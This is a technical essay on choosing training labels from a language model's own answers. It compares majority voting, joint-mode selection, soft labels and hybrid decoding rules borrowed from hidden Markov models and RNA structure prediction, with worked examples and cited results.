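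Suppose a model trains on 1,000 true-or-false claims, 200 of them about one topic, and 800 of the labels are correct. If the 200 errors are scattered at random, the rule "answer correctly" fits 800 labels, and no simple rule fits more. A model that looks for the best simple rule can then learn to answer correctly and become more accurate than its labels. If the errors are instead exactly the 200 claims about that topic, the rule "answer correctly, except on this topic, where the answer is reversed" fits all 1,000 labels. A model that learns this rule will get every new claim on the topic wrong.

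Choosing answers jointly makes the second kind of error more likely, because it favours labels that a model can predict from one another. Such labels may all be right, or they may all follow the same mistaken rule. In the example with three viewpoints, training on the joint mode teaches the model one whole viewpoint, while training on the marginal modes teaches it a mixture that nobody holds.

Contradictory votes, like those about 91, train the model toward conflicting answers, so it may learn neither fact well. But a developer who notices the contradiction can drop or check both labels. Choosing the answers jointly removes this sign of an error, whether it has corrected the wrong label or changed the right one.

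So far this is only an argument, and its weak point is that voting on each question separately doesn't guarantee unrelated errors. Although chance errors in the vote are unrelated, errors in the model's most probable answers often have a common cause. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, the model judged each statement separately, yet its zero-shot answers still followed political leaning.

In the closest measurement, Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors, which is also evidence against simply preferring scattered errors. Perhaps ICM's errors came from a concept close to the right one, which the examples still conveyed clearly, while random errors obscured it. However, the comparison used the labels as examples in a prompt, and its random errors didn't come from votes, so it can't show what would happen if a developer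 fine-tuned one model on joint labels and another on voted labels.

### Keeping the probabilities

A hard label keeps only the winning answer, so a 45–35–20 split and a 98–1–1 split produce the same label, although the winning answer in the first is far more likely to be wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection to TTRL and proposes rewards that use the whole distribution of answers.

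A soft label keeps the probability of each candidate answer. If the model trains to predict answers with log-loss, a soft label of 45% B, 35% C and 20% A gives the lowest loss when the model reproduces exactly those probabilities. Training therefore preserves the uncertainty, including the 35% probability of C. But if the probabilities came from the same model with the same prompt, it already reproduces them and learns nothing. Soft labels can help only when they come from a better source than that, such as prompts with many examples, an average over different orders, or probabilities corrected by a logical constraint.

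Using a separate soft label for each question also loses the correlations between answers. In the sauce example, treating the labels as independent puts mayo on both for 9% of people instead of 30%, the same result as debate with simultaneous replies. Training on whole answer sets sampled from the joint distribution would keep the correlations, provided the model sees the questions together.

Using the vote shares as rewards is different, because reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. With the same three answers, the average reward is 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365. B's reward of 0.45 is above that and C's 0.35 is below, so training still makes B more likely and C less likely.

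Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, study training methods whose objective depends only on the distribution of final answers, the same marginal distribution that self-consistency estimates. Computing it exactly would require summing over all possible chains of reasoning, which is infeasible, so they introduce a target distribution over answers and alternate between two steps. One step sets the target from sampled responses, and the other trains the model towards it, using the logarithm of an answer's target probability as the reward.

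For a fixed target, they prove that the best model gives each chain a probability proportional to its original probability times the target probability of its answer. If the target puts all its probability on the majority answer, only chains that lead to that answer keep any probability, as in He and colleagues' theorem. If the target is the model's own answer distribution, each answer's probability is squared and rescaled, which turns 45–35–20 into 55–34–11. This is the same as adding up the probabilities of each answer's chains and then sharpening with a power of 2. This target shifts the probabilities less in each round, but repeated rounds still lead to the majority answer.

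A target can add information if it combines different wordings of a question. Mohri and colleagues consider three ways to combine them, which would have these effects in the earlier paraphrase example:

| Target | Probability that the claim is true | Log-loss if true | Log-loss if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.74 bits | 2.03 bits |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.49 bits | 1.79 bits |
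| Arithmetic mean | 0.65 | 0.62 bits | 1.51 bits |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 bits | infinite |

The geometric mean is the projection from Mohri and colleagues' 2025 paper, so that paper's guarantee of lower log-loss applies. They prove that the arithmetic mean loses little of that improvement when the wordings roughly agree. The majority vote has no such guarantee, since a wrong vote gives the correct answer zero probability. They still use it for questions with short, definite answers because it trains the model to favour a single answer.

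The experiment used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and pooled the votes for each question with those for one paraphrase of it. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.2 to 7.8 points. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, accuracy barely changed for two models and rose about one point for the third.

A second version rewards each response for its average similarity to all the others, which is how MBR decoding scores a candidate. This gives partial credit to answers that differ only in wording. It raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4.6 to 9.2 points and exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.4 to 13.5 points. A more lenient TriviaQA score, which counts shared words, rose by only 0.6 to 7.8 points, so part of the improvement may be in how the models phrased their answers. The experiments didn't include TTRL without paraphrases, so they don't show how much the paraphrases contributed.

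## Which rules lie between the two, and when does each suit?

Engineers and biologists faced the choice between the joint mode and the marginal modes decades before language models existed, and they developed rules that combine the two. A developer can use these rules to choose a language model's labels, but the shortcuts that make them fast to compute in biology don't apply to language models.

### Two ways to decode a hidden sequence

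A hidden Markov model describes a chain of hidden states, each of which depends only on the one before it and produces an observation. In a protein, for example, the observations are the amino acids, and the hidden states are local shapes such as a helix, strand or irregular coil. Choosing a state for every position is like answering a batch of questions, and the resulting path is an answer set.

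Viterbi decoding finds the most probable path, which is the joint mode. Posterior decoding finds the most probable state at each position, which gives the marginal modes. A chain with 167 positions and six possible states has about 10¹³⁰ paths, but neither method has to list them. Viterbi decoding moves along the chain and keeps only the most probable path ending in each state. Posterior decoding adds up the probabilities of all the paths through each state, in one pass in each direction. Each pass needs about 6 × 6 = 36 steps per position.

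Lember and Koloydenko (2010), in *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models*, compared Viterbi and posterior decoding on 25,713 proteins averaging 167 positions. Viterbi decoding got the state wrong at 59.7% of positions, and posterior decoding at 46.1%. On average, Viterbi decoding did worse than a method that ignored the amino acids and mostly predicted coil. Some of the 13.6-point gap between Viterbi and posterior decoding comes from the crudeness of the model, because the gap was only 7.5 points on simulated proteins, which followed the model exactly.

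However, posterior decoding produced an impossible path for 74% of the real proteins. The model has separate states for the beginning, middle and end of a long helix, and a path can't go straight from coil to the middle of a helix. Suppose position 80 is probably inside a helix that could have begun at any of several earlier positions. "Middle of a helix" may then be the most probable state at position 80, even though "beginning of a helix" isn't the most probable state at any position. In that case, posterior decoding would predict a helix with no beginning.

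The two methods can also agree almost completely. Bæk, Coll Macià and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced posterior analyses of hidden Markov models*, applied both to yearly counts of major earthquakes from 1900 to 2006, using a two-state model. The results differed in only two of the 107 years.

### Restricting the marginal modes to possible paths

The simplest repair keeps the per-position score but considers only possible paths:

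restricted choice = the possible y with the highest p₁(y₁) + … + pₙ(yₙ)

Lember and Koloydenko show that a pass much like Viterbi decoding can find a possible path that gets the most positions right on average, according to the model's probabilities. For one protein with 149 positions, posterior decoding made 68 errors but gave an impossible path. When restricted to possible paths, it made 70 errors, while Viterbi decoding made 84.

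A path can use only allowed transitions between states and still be impossible, because one of its states could not have produced the observed symbol. Lember and Koloydenko construct an example and note that an earlier version of the method checked only transitions. Similarly, a set of labels can be logically consistent and still conflict with something stated in the questions.

Some programs multiply the marginal probabilities instead of adding them. This can change the result only when some combinations of answers are ruled out, because otherwise choosing the most probable answer to each question maximizes both the sum and the product. Suppose one allowed pair of answers has marginal probabilities of 0.55 and 0.10, and another has 0.30 and 0.30. The first pair has the higher sum (0.65 against 0.60), but the second has the higher product (0.09 against 0.055). Adding gives the higher expected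 accuracy, while multiplying tends to avoid sets that contain a very improbable answer.

### Block rules and the hybrid risk

A possible path can still be extremely improbable. In a 1989 tutorial, Lawrence Rabiner suggested maximizing the expected number of correct overlapping blocks of two or three neighbouring states. Blocks of length one give the marginal modes, and a block spanning the whole chain gives the joint mode, so longer blocks might seem to guarantee a more probable path.

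Lember and Koloydenko found that with blocks of two, 71% of the paths were still impossible. For 7% of the proteins, the block rule gave an impossible path although posterior decoding gave a possible one. The rule adds up the probabilities of the blocks, so a few very probable blocks can make up for one with a probability of zero.

Multiplying the block probabilities solves this problem, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. For three positions and blocks of two, with the shorter pieces at each end included, the product is:

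p(y₁) × p(y₁, y₂) × p(y₂, y₃) × p(y₃) = p(y₁, y₂, y₃) × p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × p₃(y₃)

The two sides are equal because y₃ depends on y₁ only through y₂. The right-hand side is the joint probability multiplied by the product of the marginals, so this block rule is a compromise between the joint mode and the marginal modes. Lember and Koloydenko extend it to a hybrid risk with an adjustable weight α between 0 and 1:

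hybrid risk of y = −(1/n) × {α × log p(y) + (1 − α) × [log p₁(y₁) + … + log pₙ(yₙ)]}

The best path is the one with the lowest risk. Setting α to 0 gives the marginal modes, and 1 gives the joint mode. Blocks of length k correspond to α = (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for pairs and 0.9 for blocks of ten.

In the sauce example, mustard and ketchup have the lower risk until α reaches about 0.36, and mayo on both has the lower risk above that.

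Lember and Koloydenko prove that the hybrid path always has nonzero probability if α is above 0. Raising α never lowers the path's joint probability and never raises the product of its marginals. The number of errors need not move in only one direction. On the protein with 149 positions, the hybrid path had 70 errors at α = 0.05, 81 at α = 0.5 and 85 at α = 0.9, one more than Viterbi decoding. Computing the hybrid path takes about as long as Viterbi or posterior decoding.

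To choose α, Bæk and colleagues simulate data from the fitted model, so they know the true states. They decode the data with many values of α and plot accuracy against the log-probability of the path. In their simulations, the curve is bow-shaped, so a moderate α lowers one score only a little while raising the other a lot. They rescale both axes and choose the α at the point where a 45-degree line meets the curve.

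The chosen α ranged from 0.123 to 0.45 across nine models, so no single setting suits every problem. The 45-degree line is only a convention, and a lower α suits someone who cares mainly about accuracy.

Bæk and colleagues also tested which method got whole blocks right most often. Posterior decoding was best for single positions, hybrid decoding for medium-length blocks, and Viterbi decoding for very long blocks.

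### Centroids in RNA and DNA

An RNA molecule is a chain of bases that folds back on itself, and some of the bases pair up. The traditional method predicts these pairs by finding the structure with the lowest free energy. This is also the most probable structure, or joint mode, under the usual thermodynamic model.

The centroid is the structure that differs from the model's other structures by the fewest pairs on average. If p(i, j) is the probability that bases i and j pair up, *RNAalifold* gives the average distance of a structure S as:

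distance of S = sum of [1 − p(i, j)] over the pairs in S + sum of p(i, j) over the pairs not in S

Including a pair reduces this distance only if the pair's probability is above 1/2, so the centroid contains exactly the pairs that are more likely than not. It is therefore the set of marginal modes.

No two of these pairs share a base. Two pairs that share a base can't both be present, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and can't both be above 1/2. *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* (Hamada, Kiryu and colleagues, 2011) shows that the same guarantee holds for any problem whose only constraints are of the form "at most one of these is true". A requirement that at least one be true breaks this guarantee, which is why the marginal modes failed in the example of three claims.

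Hamada and colleagues also generalise the centroid. They give γ points for each true pair included and one point for each false pair left out, which favours pairs with a probability above 1/(γ + 1). This threshold is 50% at γ = 1, 25% at γ = 3 and 75% at γ = 1/3. When it is below 50%, conflicting pairs can both pass, so a program has to search for the best combination. Efficient algorithms exist for RNA structure and sequence alignment, but Hamada and colleagues know of none for evolutionary trees.

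Hajiaghayi, Condon and Hoos (2012) compared these approaches on more than 2,000 RNA molecules in *Analysis of energy-based algorithms for RNA secondary structure prediction*. They used the F-measure, which balances the share of true base pairs a method finds against the share of its predicted pairs that are correct. The best scores were 0.686 for the most probable structure, 0.680 for a method that maximizes expected accuracy from the pair probabilities, and 0.711 for a generalised centroid with γ chosen separately for each molecule.

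Using marginal probabilities was not enough to beat the joint mode. The most probable structure scored significantly higher than the expected-accuracy method with two of the four sets of energy parameters, significantly lower with one, and about the same with the fourth. The method whose threshold was adjusted to suit the F-measure clearly scored best.

Centroids can also show how uncertain an answer is. In *Measuring Global Credibility with Application to Local Sequence Alignment*, Webb-Robertson, McCue and Lawrence (2008) aligned human and rodent DNA, matching letters in one sequence to the corresponding letters in the other. The most probable alignments had probabilities between 10⁻³⁷ and 10⁻²⁴⁹. For each pair of sequences, the researchers sampled 1,000 alignments and measured the radius around the centroid that contained 95% of them, then did the same around the most probable alignment.

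For the regions next to genes, this distance was smaller for the centroid in 19 of 20 cases, and by more than 600 base pairs in 11 of them. For the genes themselves, which are very similar in humans and rodents, the two alignments were about equally good. The test measures how well an alignment represents the model's distribution, not whether it is biologically correct. Even the centroid often represented the distribution poorly. In 17 of the 20 cases, its distance was more than half the maximum.

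A centroid alignment also leaves a letter unmatched if no match has a probability above 1/2. This is a natural form of abstention.

Centroids work badly when the distribution has separate clusters. Hamada and colleagues warn that the centroid can be a "chimeric" structure that combines parts of incompatible ones, like the set of marginal modes in the example with three viewpoints. They credit Ding and colleagues with the remedy, which is to sort the sampled structures into clusters and compute a centroid for each. Webb-Robertson and colleagues also recommend a separate estimate for each cluster.

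### What the probabilities cost in a language model

In a hidden Markov model, each state depends directly only on its neighbours, so a quick pass along the chain can find the best sequence of states. This doesn't work for a language model, because each answer can depend on every other answer in the prompt. The computation needed to search for the best set of answers depends mainly on how many times the model has to run.

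For a batch of 256 yes-or-no questions, suppose a developer averages each marginal probability over eight prompts with different examples or orders. This takes 256 × 8 = 2,048 runs, and each extra round of relabelling the examples adds 2,048 more. ICM needs about 33,000 runs for the same batch. Doubling the batch size doubles the number of runs for the marginals but quadruples it for ICM.

Calculating the joint probability of one answer set takes little compute. If the prompt contains every question with its proposed answer, a single model run gives the probability of each answer conditional on the earlier ones. Averaging over eight question orders takes eight long runs, while calculating mutual predictability from scratch takes 256, one for each answer. The search for good answer sets is the compute-intensive part of finding the joint mode, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible sets.

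### Consistent labels, one question at a time

Computing the restricted marginal modes requires only the marginal probabilities and a list of constraints. Suppose a model compares three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt, and gives a probability of 0.65 that A is better than B, 0.60 that B is better than C, and 0.55 that C is better than A. A single joint distribution over rankings can produce all three probabilities, but the marginal modes form a cycle.

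| Labels | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A (marginal modes) | 60.0% |
| Ranking A, B, C | 56.7% |
| Ranking C, A, B | 53.3% |
| Ranking B, C, A | 50.0% |

The best consistent choice reverses the least certain comparison, which lowers expected accuracy by 3.3 points. Finding it requires no extra model runs. With five responses, a program can check all 120 rankings instantly, though large networks of constraints may need a more sophisticated search.

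If the model's probabilities themselves break the constraints, it makes sense to correct them first, as Mohri and colleagues do with their projection. Shrivastava and colleagues used a similar, simple method for mathematics problems, and it did well on two of their three tasks.

### Joint choices within small groups

Another compromise is to divide the batch into groups of linked questions. The developer chooses the most probable combination of answers for each group, without requiring the groups to be consistent with each other. This maximizes the expected number of groups that are entirely correct, for the same reason that choosing the most probable answer to each question maximizes the expected number of correct answers.

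Small groups also limit how much per-question accuracy the joint choice can lose. The worst-case results of Dembczyński and colleagues apply to each group separately, so the average loss over the batch can't exceed the worst case for one group. For yes-or-no questions, the worst case is 16.7 percentage points for pairs, 22.2 for groups of three, 33.3 for groups of four and 98.4 for a single group of 256.

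Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. Scoring all of them for 64 groups, with eight orders each, takes 64 × 16 × 8 = 8,192 runs. Putting the same 256 questions in groups of ten gives 1,024 combinations per group and more than 200,000 runs in total. Someone also has to decide which questions belong together. Constraints between questions in different groups don't affect which answers are chosen, so contradictions between groups can remain.

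Sometimes each correct answer is worth something, but a fully correct group is worth extra. If the bonus is b, the best choice for a group of g questions is the combination with the highest value of:

p₁(y₁) + … + p_g(y_g) + b × p(y₁, …, y_g)

In the sauce example, answering mustard and ketchup scores 0.70 + 0.175b, while answering mayo for both scores 0.60 + 0.30b, where b is the bonus for getting both right. Mayo scores higher when b is above 0.8, that is, when getting both right is worth more than an extra 0.8 of a correct answer. Unlike α, the bonus has a direct practical meaning. It has little effect in large groups, because any set of answers is very unlikely to be entirely right.

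### Weights and powers for a whole batch

The hybrid risk uses logarithms, so the joint probability still matters in a large batch. A developer could sample 100 answer sets, add the restricted marginal modes as another candidate, and choose the set with the lowest risk. With eight orders per set, this would take about 800 long runs, plus the runs needed to sample the sets and estimate the marginals. This finds only the best of the candidates, because no fast method can search all possible sets.

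The marginal part of the risk also partly protects against identical labels. In the earlier example of 100 statements, where "all true" was the joint mode, the more accurate mixture of labels has a lower hybrid risk than "all true" until α reaches about 0.82.

Another way to move between the two choices is to run a Gibbs sampler at a moderate β and take the most frequent answer to each question. This method is much more sensitive to batch size. In the same example, "all true" already dominates the samples at β = 1.2. Redrawing 256 answers a hundred times also takes 25,600 long runs, and a hundred rounds may be too few if the sampler mixes slowly.

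Lember and Koloydenko study an equivalent rule for hidden Markov models, where a short calculation replaces the sampling. They object that intermediate settings may not be optimal for any explicit score. However, the most frequent answers at a given β are the marginal modes of the sharpened distribution, so they maximize per-question accuracy if the sharpened probabilities are right. Raising β therefore makes sense when the leading answer sets are correct more often than the model's probabilities imply. In the example with three viewpoints, the most frequent answers switch to the leading viewpoint when β exceeds about 2.4.

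Bæk and colleagues' method could help choose α. The developer would sample answer sets from the language model, treat each one as the truth in turn, and measure how accurate the hybrid choice was. But this would only balance the two scores according to the model's own probabilities, and it can't show whether those probabilities are correct.

### Leaving uncertain questions unlabelled

If a correct label scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and a blank scores 0, a label raises the expected score only when its probability of being correct is above c/(1 + c). For c = 3, the threshold is 75%.

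Suppose a model has 95% confidence in half of its answers and 60% in the other half, and both figures match its actual accuracy. Labelling everything gives an accuracy of 77.5%. Labelling only the confident half gives 95%, but with half as many labels. Abstaining on the less confident half needs no extra model runs, but it needs well-calibrated probabilities. It also can't remove confident mistakes, and the training set may end up consisting mostly of easy questions.

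For linked questions, the threshold can apply to the probability of the whole combination of answers. A developer could also treat contradictory marginal modes as a warning and set aside that group of questions for human review.

### Which rule for which use

The right choice depends on how someone will use the answers. The table assumes that the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

| Use | Suitable rule | Support |
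|---|---|---|
| Separate reward labels | Marginal modes, restricted to consistent sets | A theorem, and good results from a similar method |
| Facts that someone will use together | Joint choice within each small group | A theorem, but no test on language-model labels |
| Steps of one proof or plan | Joint mode of the whole, plus a check if possible | A theorem about exact-set accuracy |
| Picking out one viewpoint | Clusters of answer sets, then marginal modes within one | Used in biology, but untested here |
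| Wrong labels cost more than missing ones | Leave out answers below a threshold | A theorem, if the probabilities are calibrated |

Training usually uses reward labels one at a time, so an extra correct label helps even if others are wrong. The theorem covers the accuracy of the labels but not the quality of the model trained on them, which also depends on whether the errors follow a pattern.

When someone will use several facts together, mismatched answers can be worse than answers that are consistent but wrong. If a model extracts a drug and a dose from a medical record, pairing the right drug with another drug's dose could be dangerous. The model should treat the drug and dose as one group and have a high threshold for giving any answer.

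The steps of a proof depend on one another even more. If a theorem has one proof by induction and another by contradiction, choosing the most probable version of each step separately could combine the start of one with the end of the other. Choosing a whole proof avoids this. But there may be many valid proofs, and the most probable candidate may contain an error, so independently checking several sampled proofs is better than relying on probability alone. The same applies to plans when a program can simulate the result.

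The joint mode is a poor way to find the viewpoint with the most support, because it favours viewpoints whose answers don't vary. Suppose one viewpoint has a total probability of 0.6, and under it each of ten claims is independently true with probability 0.9. A rival viewpoint has a probability of 0.4, and under it all ten claims are always false. "All false" is the joint mode, with a probability of 0.40. "All true", the most probable set of answers under the first viewpoint, has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.21.

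Clustering the sampled answer sets would show that the first viewpoint has more total probability, and the most common answer to each question within its cluster would be "true". This method requires enough samples to see each cluster and a reasonable way to separate them. It also finds only the viewpoint to which the model assigns the most probability. If a false viewpoint is more common in the training data than the true one, the largest cluster will be wrong, and the developer will need a few verified answers to questions on which the clusters disagree.
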